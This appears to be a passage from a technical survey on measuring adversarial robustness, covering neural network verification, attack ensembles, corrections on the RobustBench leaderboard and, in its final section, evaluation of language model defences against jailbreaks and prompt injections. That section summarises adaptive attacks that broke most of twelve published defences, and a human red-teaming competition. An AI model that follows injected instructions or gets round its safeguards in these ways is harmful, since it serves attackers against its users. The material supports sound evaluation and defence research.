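AutoAttack's figures for the top CIFAR-10 models may be more than 0.40 points above the truth, because training a network to be verifiable changes how it behaves inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs. At a budget of 0.1, an average of 121 ReLUs might switch in the network trained with a verification method, compared with 546 in the one trained on adversarial examples. The second network took almost forty times as long to verify.

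A network whose ReLUs rarely switch is nearly linear within the perturbation budget, and gradient attacks work best on such networks. AutoAttack's figure may therefore be closer to the true robust accuracy for the verifiable model than for an ordinary adversarially trained one.

A low certified bound does not show that a network is weak, because the bound also depends on the verification method. Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with interval arithmetic and then verified it at 8/255. Interval arithmetic proved 26.66% of the images safe. Two linear relaxations, which are usually much tighter, proved only 17.32% and 8.56%, because the network had adapted to the method used in its training. All three figures are valid lower bounds on the same robust accuracy, so the highest is the most informative.

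Verifiers have improved a great deal, especially for $\ell_2$ perturbations. Many of them enclose the $\ell_2$ ball of allowed perturbations in a box. For an input with $n$ values, the box's corners are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the verifier must rule out errors at perturbations up to about 55 times as long as the budget allows. Semidefinite programming, a more powerful kind of optimisation, preserves the ball's round shape but becomes impractical above about 10,000 neurons.

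Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, combined the two approaches by adding one parameter per layer to a fast linear relaxation. They tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters, using 200 images and an $\ell_2$ budget of 8/255:

| Method | Accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Proved by a standard linear relaxation | 2.5% | 47 seconds |
| Proved by the same approach with branch and bound | 5.0% | 289 seconds |
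| Proved by SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 seconds |
| Left by PGD | 72.5% | – |

The new method narrowed the gap between the bounds from 70 points to nine. But the budget was about 0.031, one sixteenth of the $\ell_2$ budget on RobustBench. The network was also trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its output can change. A WideResNet-28-10, a medium-sized network by leaderboard standards, has about 36 million parameters.

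Without that kind of training, SDP-CROWN becomes much looser. It describes the possible values in each layer with an ellipsoid aligned to the coordinate axes. A weight matrix usually rotates and stretches the ellipsoid, and enclosing the result in a new aligned one can add a lot of empty space. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rotated shape instead. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without a limit on the Lipschitz constant, this improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and by 27% to 63.5% with branch and bound. This removes one obstacle to verifying ordinary networks, but the test networks are still much easier to verify than the leading models on RobustBench.

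Computing time is the other obstacle. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, a 2026 paper on training verifiable networks, tests networks for TinyImageNet and reduced-size ImageNet pictures. It first tries quickly computed bounds, then a PGD attack, and only then branch and bound, with a limit of 600 seconds per image. If every image in a test set of 10,000 reached the limit, one machine would need 69 days.

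The annual verification competition indicates the scale current tools can manage. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics card. The benchmarks include image classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, but the time limits for all the cases in one benchmark can total at most six hours, which would be about two seconds per image for 10,000 images.

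The 2026 competition also tightened its rules on rounding errors. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove an image safe while another received credit for attacking it successfully. Counterexamples must now meet the limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers still assume exact arithmetic, while real networks round their results. A proof may therefore not cover an image that lies extremely close to a decision boundary.

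Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for much larger networks. It classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. But its guarantee is probabilistic and applies to the voting classifier, so it gives no lower bound for the original network.

### Measuring against the best known attacks

Without a useful proof, evaluators can at least measure how close an attack comes to the best result of many attacks combined. Scionis and colleagues call that combined result the attack frontier. They use attacks that look for the smallest harmful perturbation. If attack $a$ finds one of size $d_a(x)$ for image $x$, the frontier for a pool $\mathcal A$ is

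$$d_{a^\star}(x) = \min_{a \in \mathcal A} d_a(x).$$

Each attack produces a curve $\rho_a(\varepsilon)$, the share of images that survive at budget $\varepsilon$, and the frontier has its own curve, $\rho_{a^\star}(\varepsilon)$. If $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero, the area under an attack's curve is

$$\mathrm{AUREC}_a = \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\min}} \rho_a(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon .$$

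A stronger attack leaves a smaller area. The Attack Optimality Index (AOI) compares the area that the attack removes with the area that the whole pool removes:

$$\mathrm{AOI}(a) = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_a}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_{\min} - \mathrm{AUREC}_{a^\star}},$$

where $\rho(0)$ is the clean accuracy. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere has an AOI of 1. This is the same kind of score that Cinà and colleagues reported for individual attacks. (The Defense Optimality Index applies a similar idea to models.)

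Suppose a network classifies three clean images correctly, and two attacks find these smallest perturbations, in brightness steps:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Area | AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 6 | 8 | 5.33 | 0.8 |
| Attack B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5.33 | 0.8 |
| Frontier | 2 | 4 | 8 | 4.67 | 1 |

Here $\varepsilon_{\min}$ is 8, so attack A removes an area of 2.67 out of a possible 3.33. The two attacks reach the frontier only when used together.

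Running every attack in a large pool takes a lot of compute, so Scionis and colleagues build smaller ensembles for a fixed number of queries (forward or backward passes through the network). They build them greedily, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* does, but at each step they choose the change that most increases the AOI per added query, averaged over 17 training models.

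The procedure produces ensembles of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, each extending the one before, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. In the largest $\ell_\infty$ ensemble, versions of Auto-PGD adapted to look for small perturbations use 7,500 of the 12,000 queries.

### The 2026 comparison with AutoAttack

Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 models that they had not used to build them, with 1,000 images for each. AutoAttack reports a result at only one budget, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the points to estimate its curve. The table shows the results for the 12,000-query ensemble:

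| Norm | Models on which its AOI equals or beats AutoAttack's | Models on which its accuracy figure is as low or lower at the standard budget | Average difference from AutoAttack's accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| $\ell_2$ | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensemble usually estimates the whole curve better, but AutoAttack remains slightly stronger at the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget, the task it was designed for. AutoAttack also used fewer queries, averaging at most 6,691 per image for any of these models.

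Under $\ell_2$ perturbations, one ImageNet model classified 20.3% of the images correctly against AutoAttack and 15.5% against the ensemble, so AutoAttack's figure was at least 4.8 points too high on those images. But that model had been trained against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, the ensemble never gave a lower figure than AutoAttack. The large improvements therefore concern models tested outside their intended threat model and give little reason to doubt the figures on RobustBench's $\ell_2$ leaderboard.

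### Why the frontier is not the truth

An AOI of 100% means that no attack in the pool did better, but it doesn't limit how much better an attack outside the pool could do. If every attack on the toy network started at $d = 0$ and followed the slope, they would all stop at −0.9 and miss the error at 0.9.

An attack can score just below 100% and still miss a noticeable number of images at one budget. On one ImageNet model, the 12,000-query ensemble had an $\ell_\infty$ AOI of 99.37% but left 33.1% of the images correctly classified at the standard budget, where AutoAttack left 32.2%. The AOI averages over all budgets, so missing nine images in 1,000 at one budget hardly changes it.

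Scionis and colleagues also used a pool of only gradient-based white-box attacks. They acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate defences with gradient masking or non-differentiable parts. All the attacks may fail on such a defence for the same reason, and the frontier would be far too high. Adding black-box attacks would help, but a defence like the dummy-class network may still need an attack with a loss designed for it.

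The same limitation affects a shortcut that Scionis and colleagues propose for comparing defences. If a new model's curve under the 4,000-query ensemble is below an established model's curve under the 12,000-query one, they reject the new model without further tests. More queries can only lower the new model's curve, so the shortcut correctly predicts the result of the full 12,000-query comparison. But it doesn't prove that the new model is less robust, because a better attack might lower the established model's curve below the new model's. To rule that out, an evaluator would need a certified lower bound for the established model that is higher than the new model's attack figure.

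## Recording and reading results on a leaderboard

Leaderboards exist partly to track how models' figures fall as attacks improve. Their organisers have tried ranking attacks, collecting claims and running a standard test.

### Ranking attacks on a fixed network

In *mnist challenge*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained one robust MNIST network and ranked other researchers' attacks on it. They released the code and architecture but at first kept the weights secret, so attackers had to create adversarial images on other networks and see whether those images also fooled this one. The organisers also published a digital fingerprint of the weights file, so that anyone could later confirm that the released file was the one used to score the attacks.

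Each entry was a file containing altered versions of all 10,000 test images. The organisers ran a script that checked that the images stayed within the budget of 0.3 and the allowed pixel range, then counted how many the network still classified correctly. This made every result easy to verify, whatever method had produced it.

The best entry in this phase left an accuracy of 92.76%. In autumn 2017 the group released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, on which the record fell as follows:

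| Date | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
| Early 2019 | Adaptive version of the same attack | 88.06% |
| October 2020 | PCROS | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

The record fell by 156 images in about 16 months, then by only six in the next two and a half years. The leaderboard also includes Square Attack, which uses no gradients and left accuracy at 88.25%. Many different attacks on one network are therefore better evidence that a figure is close to the true value than a single run of any standard suite.

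*cifar10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same format for a CIFAR-10 network. White-box attacks had lowered its accuracy from 47.04% to 44.71% by August 2018.

Both leaderboards rank individual files, so they don't show how many images survive every attack. The organisers could have calculated this from the files they received. A bigger limitation is that each leaderboard covers one network, so researchers can't use either to compare defences. Croce and colleagues also warn that attackers may have overfitted their methods to the few networks that everyone tests. When they wrote, only 0.03 and 0.04 points separated the three best attacks on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. The MNIST challenge stopped accepting entries in May 2022.

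### Collecting claims for others to test

The website robust-ml lists defences instead of attacks. Each row gives a defence's threat model, its clean accuracy and its developers' claim, with a column for outside analyses. Stating the claim with its threat model gives other researchers something specific to disprove.

The claims are hard to compare because developers stated them in different ways. One gives an attacker's success rate of 0.45%. Another gives 86% accuracy, but only on images that the original network classified correctly. A third is for attacks limited by the average size of the perturbations instead of the maximum.

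The website also depended entirely on volunteers to test the claims. Croce and colleagues report that people did not submit evaluations often enough to give a comprehensive picture of recent defences. For three CIFAR-10 papers, RobustBench now has a figure that readers can compare with the claim on robust-ml:

| Defence | Claim on robust-ml | Best known on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 46% at 8/255 | 44.04% at 8/255 |
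| Training against attacks on hidden layers | 53.82% at 0.03 | 49.12% at 8/255 |
| Restricting the hidden space | 32.32% at 8/255 | 0.28% at 8/255 |

The last claim comes from robust-ml's separate list of preprints, which gives a clean accuracy of 90.62%. RobustBench lists 89.16%, so the two entries may describe different networks from the same paper. The middle row compares results at slightly different budgets, but that is unlikely to explain a drop of almost five points.

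### How a result gets onto RobustBench

RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model as a standard test, and anyone who finds a stronger attack can submit the lower figure it produces. According to its website, RobustBench invites these results because developers might otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack.

A new model goes through these steps:

1. The developers check that the model meets the three restrictions (useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation loop) and publish a paper about it. A preprint is enough.
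2. They run RobustBench's software, which measures clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack and saves both in a small file. They add details such as the architecture, the budget, any extra training data and the robust accuracy reported in their paper.
3. They fill in the "New Model(s)" form on the project's code repository and share the trained weights, either publicly or only with the organisers.
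4. The organisers run the standard evaluation themselves.

The file shows how much a paper overestimated robustness. In Croce and colleagues' example in the software's documentation, a model from 2020 has a reported robust accuracy of 58%, but 53.42% under AutoAttack.

Developers who haven't yet shared their weights can get a temporary entry if they run AutoAttack themselves. The organisers mark the result as unverified and may remove it if the developers never share the weights. Letting developers share weights only with the organisers brings more models onto the leaderboard, but outsiders can't run new white-box attacks on those models. The documentation lists 76 publicly downloadable CIFAR-10 models for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, while the leaderboard has 99 rows.

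Someone with a better attack on an existing model fills in a different form, "New external evaluation(s)". Three columns of the leaderboard then show what is known about the model's robustness:

- **AutoAttack robust accuracy** is the result of the standard test.
- **Best known robust accuracy** is the lowest figure from AutoAttack and any other recorded evaluation. If nobody has submitted a lower one, this column repeats AutoAttack's figure.
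- **AA eval. potentially unreliable** shows whether AutoAttack gave its warning about Square Attack. For 32 of the 99 rows, the entry is "Unknown".

The same number in the first two columns can therefore mean either that other attacks did no better or that nobody tried any.

### Fourteen corrections in 95 rows

Carlini preserved a copy of the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table from about 2024 while using it as a test question for a language model. It has 95 rows, including an ordinary network with no defence. In 14 of them, the best known figure is lower than AutoAttack's:

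| Evaluation that gave the lower figure | Rows | Further images broken per model |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack with MultiTargeted, by the models' developers | 11 | 1 to 13 |
| Adaptive AutoAttack on MixedNUTS, by its developers | 1 | 37 |
| Transferred examples on a neural ODE model | 1 | 708 |
| Repeated Square Attack on k-winners-take-all | 1 | 1,110 |

Developers' own evaluations produced 12 of the 14 corrections. The column was meant to encourage outside evaluation, but by 2024 it mostly held results from developers who had tested their own models with unusual care. RobustBench had the same shortage of volunteers as robust-ml, but its standard test made the consequences less serious.

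MixedNUTS combines the outputs of a robust network and an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 95.19%, slightly higher than the 94.78% of the undefended network in the table. Its developers' adaptive evaluation lowered its robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. Its rank did not change, because the models directly above and below it had 70.69% and 68.06%.

### The stable neural ODE

The neural ODE model came out in 2021, and its AutoAttack figure of 71.28% would have topped the 2024 table. Its developers added a neural ODE block to a network by Rebuffi and colleagues. The block uses an ordinary differential equation to describe how the network's internal values change, and solves it with the block's input as the starting value to get the output.

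The block is designed to have Lyapunov-stable equilibrium points. An equilibrium is a point where motion stops, and it is Lyapunov-stable if every path that starts close enough to it stays close. This is meant to keep a slightly altered image near the path of the original, so that it receives the same label.

Under AutoAttack, the new model kept 470 more images than the original network, which had 66.58%. But AutoAttack also gave its warning, so the gradient-based attacks might have been missing many adversarial examples. A further evaluation avoided the block's gradients altogether:

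1. Run Auto-PGD on the original network.
2. Give the resulting images to the complete model, including the neural ODE block.
3. Count every image that the complete model gets wrong.

This is a transfer attack, and its successes count the same as those of any other attack. Together with AutoAttack, the transferred images lowered the model's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%, and the model dropped to twelfth place.

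The corrected figure is 2.36 points below the original network's best known figure of 66.56%, so the leaderboard provides no evidence that the block improved robustness. The block may have reduced it, though attack figures alone cannot prove that.

The choice of column also affects how much progress the field appears to have made. The record in the "best known" column rose from 66.56% in 2021 to 71.07% in 2023, but by AutoAttack alone, a model from 2021 still held the record in 2024.

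### Results that never reached the column

The "best known" column gives the lowest figure on RobustBench for each model, which is not always the lowest one published. The TRADES row still shows AutoAttack's result of 53.08%, although in 2019 Gowal and colleagues reported 53.07% with MultiTargeted and 53.05% with several attacks combined. RobustBench also omits their slightly lower 2020 results for two other models.

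These omissions are too small to affect any conclusion about the defences, but they show that published results don't appear on the leaderboard automatically. If a paper reported a much larger drop for some model and nobody submitted the result, the model's row would stay the same.

Results can also be spread across several leaderboards. TRADES had its own leaderboard for white-box attacks, and *LAFEAT*, a paper on attacks that use a network's internal features, reports matching the best result there. Finding the lowest known figure for a model can therefore require searching for papers that attack it as well as checking its row on RobustBench.

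### The standings in 2026

By April 2026 the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ table had 99 rows, four more than the earlier copy. The new rows are two networks by Bartoldson and colleagues and two that use a method called MeanSparse. The table shows the top seven models and the neural ODE model (accuracy in per cent):

| Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known | Rank by AutoAttack | Rank by best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
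| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 | 2 | 1 |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 1 | 2 |
| WideResNet-82-8, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 | 4 | 3 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 | 6 | 4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 | 7 | 5 |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19 | 70.08 | 69.71 | 8 | 6 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24 | 72.08 | 68.94 | 3 | 7 |
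| Neural ODE | 93.73 | 71.28 | 64.20 | 5 | 16 |

*MeanSparse* (2024) describes modifying a robust network after training by adding an operation that removes small variations of the network's internal values around their mean. Suppose a value has a mean of 2.0 and the operation ignores differences below 0.5. Both 2.1 and 2.3 then become 2.0, so a small change has no effect and the gradient through that value is zero. A larger change can still have an effect, as it can when a defence rounds the pixel values.

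The MeanSparse paper presents the method as a way to weaken adversarial perturbations, and reports that it raises one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%. The lower figures on RobustBench come from both versions of Auto-PGD with BPDA, which replaces the missing gradient with a usable approximation. By these figures, the two CIFAR-10 models with MeanSparse score 0.61 and 2.13 points below the networks they started from. RobustBench's lists for CIFAR-100, ImageNet and the $\ell_2$ norm show the same pattern.

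RobustBench does not mark either CIFAR-10 model as potentially unreliable, even though their listed figures are off by 2.18 and 3.14 points. When developers add a component to an existing robust network, evaluators should try BPDA and adversarial images crafted on the original network, even if AutoAttack gives no warning.

The CIFAR-100 table, also from April 2026, includes corrections from outside the models' own papers. RobustBench credits MALT, the attack by Melamed and colleagues that chooses better target classes, with lowering one model's robust accuracy from 42.67% to 42.66% and another's from 38.83% to 38.77%. MALT was published in 2024, so the organisers were still adding outside results that year or later. But the notes in the two tables don't mention any attack published after 2024, so there is no clear sign that outside evaluations have continued since then.

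New models also seem to have stopped arriving. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July 2026 study of how much clean accuracy robust models lose, counted 98 robust models in this category, all published between 2018 and 2024. That count matches the April table once its undefended network is excluded. The top model on RobustBench therefore ranks first only among submitted models, and a better defence from 2025 or 2026 may be missing.

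Bunzel calls the larger MeanSparse network the most robust model, with 75.28%, but that is its AutoAttack figure, which RobustBench had already corrected to 73.10%. Ranking by AutoAttack also brings the neural ODE model into the study's top ten. The top ten by AutoAttack have an average clean accuracy of 93.65%, compared with 93.52% for the top ten by best known accuracy. The choice of ranking therefore hardly affects the study's main subject, though it does affect which model a reader would choose.

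### Sampling error and exact comparisons

Many corrections on RobustBench are smaller than the sampling error, which is the uncertainty that comes from testing on one particular set of photographs. For robust accuracy $R$ on $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

At 70% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points, or 46 images. The drops of 1 to 13 images from the MultiTargeted evaluations are far smaller than this, and the 37-image drop for MixedNUTS is a little smaller. The neural ODE correction of 708 images is about 15 times as large.

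Even a small correction is a real change in the upper bound rather than noise. Sampling error describes how a result might change with different photographs, so it doesn't apply when two attacks are run on the same model and the same photographs. If the original attack leaves 6,658 images correctly classified and an additional attack lowers that to 6,656, the upper bound for that test set has fallen by exactly two images. Another run might break a few more or fewer, but it cannot undo the successes already found.

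This works only if both attacks are run on the same images. The outside evaluation of the CIFAR-10 network in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* gave 52.9% on 1,000 images, while RobustBench lists 54.92% for that paper's model on all 10,000. The choice of images could explain the difference. To find out, the evaluator would have to check whether AutoAttack had failed on any of the images their own attack broke.

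Comparing two models on the same photographs does involve sampling error, but less than their separate standard errors suggest. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference between their scores. If only the first model survives on $b$ images and only the second on $c$, the difference is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

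The top model on CIFAR-10 leads its MeanSparse version by 61 images. Suppose only the top model withstands the attack on 161 images, and only the MeanSparse version does on 100. The standard error of the difference is then 0.16 points, and the lead of 0.61 points is almost four times as large. If the two scores came from separate sets of images, the standard error would be 0.62 points and the lead could easily be due to chance.

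RobustBench's standard result file gives only the total for each model, so a reader who wants $b$ and $c$ has to download both models and run the attacks. Even when the lead of one model over another is measured precisely, it is still only the difference between two upper bounds.

### What to check before citing a rank

A reader should first look at the "best known" column and the note beneath the paper's title, which explains where any lower figure came from. Rerunning AutoAttack does not test that lower figure. For the larger MeanSparse model, a rerun should give about 75.28% again, because reproducing the lower figure requires a different attack.

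The notes also show whether two models are comparable:

- **Budget.** Seven CIFAR-10 rows, including TRADES, use 0.031 instead of 8/255. The difference is about 1% of the budget, but it slightly favours those models.
- **Training data.** Croce and colleagues say that extra data gives a clear advantage. The top model has a cross in the "Extra data" column, yet its note says that it used 300 million additional synthetic images.
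- **Architecture.** Some rows describe combinations of several networks, and others describe networks that their developers compressed or trained cheaply. A lower rank may reflect a different goal.

The size of the lead matters too. The top two models in the documentation's ImageNet list, at 59.68% and 59.56%, differ by six images out of 5,000. Different versions of the image-processing software have changed one model's clean accuracy by up to eight images, so the order of these two means very little. On CIFAR-10, the neural ODE model ties with another network at 64.20%, and the website lists it first while the documentation lists it second.

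A citation should give the date, threat model and type of figure along with the rank. For the top CIFAR-10 model, it could read "First on RobustBench in April 2026 for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255, with 73.71% under AutoAttack and no lower figure recorded."

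## Measuring the robustness of language model defences

Developers want a chatbot built on a large language model to refuse dangerous requests and to take instructions only from the right people. Attackers try to defeat the first aim with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get an answer that the model would normally refuse to give. They try to defeat the second with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. A chatbot's response has no single correct label, so papers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an attack works. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the measured robustness, the nearest equivalent to robust accuracy.

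As with images, a failed attack does not prove that a defence is robust, because a success rate of 2% may reflect either a strong defence or a weak test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) states that an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Text also lacks several of the features that make image results fairly easy to interpret.

### What changes when the attacker writes text

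An image benchmark defines the allowed perturbations with a norm and a budget. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent for text, where an attacker can write a prompt of any length that looks nothing like the original request. Evaluators instead specify what the attacker can see (the model's weights, its output probabilities or only its replies) and how many attempts the attacker gets.

Most defences have no certified lower bound, because a verifier needs a defined set of inputs to check exhaustively. The closest substitute is a guarantee by design. Some systems plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, so an injected instruction cannot add new ones. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. However, such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

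Text is also discrete. PGD can change a pixel value slightly, but a word can't be changed by a small amount, so a gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try next. One standard gradient attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in total, to optimise 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), whereas AutoAttack needs fewer than 10,000 passes per image. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over whole texts. Evaluators therefore have no standard attack for language models that takes little compute and works as dependably as PGD does on images.

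Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. As with restarts of PGD, extra attempts raise the chance of at least one success. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% over 90 independent attempts, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) note in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, without a jailbreak. A language model that scored the responses found no harmful answers when each request was sent once, but found at least one for half of the requests when each was sent 100 times. RobustBench can exclude randomised models, but the same rule would exclude most chatbots in use, so a success rate for a language model means little without the number of attempts.

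Finally, evaluators have to decide whether an attack worked. For an image classifier, software compares the predicted label with the correct one. For many prompt injections, software can check whether the model did what the attacker wanted, such as sending an email or deleting a file. But a jailbreak succeeds only if the response is harmful, and evaluators usually have a second model, called a judge, read the response and decide.

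### How a judge's errors break the upper bound

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 harmful requests, and the strongest allowed attack would get harmful answers to 100 of them. True robustness is then 90%. If a weaker attack gets harmful answers to only 60, measured robustness with a perfect judge is 94%, which is a valid upper bound on the true figure.

Now suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and the evaluator counts a request as broken if the judge flags any response to it. If the judge's errors are independent and extra attempts bring no further real successes, the results are:

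| Responses per request | Real successes | False alarms | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 9 | 93.1% |
| 10 | 60 | 90 | 85.0% |
| 100 | 60 | 596 | 34.4% |

With ten responses per request, the measured figure is five points below the true one, so it is no longer an upper bound. The bound holds only if every counted success is real, and 90 of these 150 are not. Harmful responses that the judge misses raise the figure instead, which makes the bound looser.

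An evaluator can restore the bound by having people check every flagged response. If there are too many to check, people can label a sample to estimate the judge's precision, the share of flagged cases that are really harmful. In the second row, precision is 60/150, or 40%. Multiplying the 15% success rate by 0.4 gives 6%, so measured robustness returns to 94%. This correction is an estimate, so it does not restore a strict bound.

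*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) applies this correction to several attacks. In one comparison, an attack that relies on heavy sampling had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. But *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling was often less affected by false positives than single responses were, because most runs contained several harmful answers. This finding is based on 400 flagged responses that two people checked by hand.

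*A Coin Flip for Safety* also concludes that judges do little better than chance. This conclusion probably overstates the problem for ordinary evaluations, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most easy refusals. The paper's counts of harmful and harmless responses are inconsistent.

Judges can also disagree because they use different definitions of success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes in a comparison of six of them. Nguyen and colleagues scored one translation-based attack on 150 combinations of request and model in three ways:

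| Scoring method | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% |
| Language model scoring refusal, detail and persuasiveness | 2.7% |

The first two methods ranked this attack as the strongest of the eight tested, and the third ranked it as the weakest. Many of the responses contained no refusal but did not answer the request.

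The largest recent benchmark effort also has a high error rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test from MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. On a sample labelled by people, the test's judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as harmful and missed 16.4% of harmful ones. If those rates applied to the whole benchmark, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still appear unsafe 37.9% of the time. The reported average rate of unsafe responses under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe responses on the benchmark than on the sample. Evaluators therefore cannot use the sample's error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

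Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Attackers can also target the judge. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's resistance to such attacks depends heavily on the underlying model and the wording of its instructions.

### Twelve defences tested again

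In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published new tests of 12 defences. Three add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate detector to filter text, and two rely on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The developers had typically tested their defences with fixed prompts, or with general-purpose attacks that used little computation.

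The researchers used gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing methods to suit each defence. They set no artificial limit on computation and checked the successful attacks by hand. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the success rate rose from a published 2% to 96%. It reached 98% for RPO, which adds an optimised prompt, and 100% for Circuit Breakers, which changes the model's training. These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because the tests used different tasks and models.

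Eight of the defences faced prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as email and calendars. The table shows the seven that developers can add to an existing model. The fixed attack is a template supplied with AgentDojo, which Nasr and colleagues ran themselves, so these are not the originally published figures. The search could make up to 800 queries per test case. All figures are attack success rates:

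| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

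The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect.

Some defences made the search less successful. PIGuard lowered the search's success rate on Gemini from 100% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%. The search had only one run per test case, and Nasr and colleagues expect that more runs would break GPT-5 Mini more often. Against MELON on a third model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked and in 95% with it.

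More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. An evaluation using only the search would therefore have reported 31% robustness when the true figure was zero.

The human result pools many people's attempts, much like using many restarts, while the search had a single run, so the comparison does not show that a typical person is better than the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. Pooling attempts is still the right way to measure robustness, as it is for attacks on images.

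The share of individual submissions that succeeded is much harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. Participants had different levels of skill, and the rules rewarded them for shortening prompts that already worked.

### How the benchmarks differ

HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, provided shared sets of harmful requests and standard ways to score the responses. HarmBench was built to compare automated attacks, and JailbreakBench was also meant to get researchers to publish their attack prompts. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes software that turns newly published attacks into code and runs them under the same settings. The MLCommons benchmark withholds its attack prompts. The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which the testing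 company Gray Swan built with government institutes and AI developers, reuses attacks from a competition.

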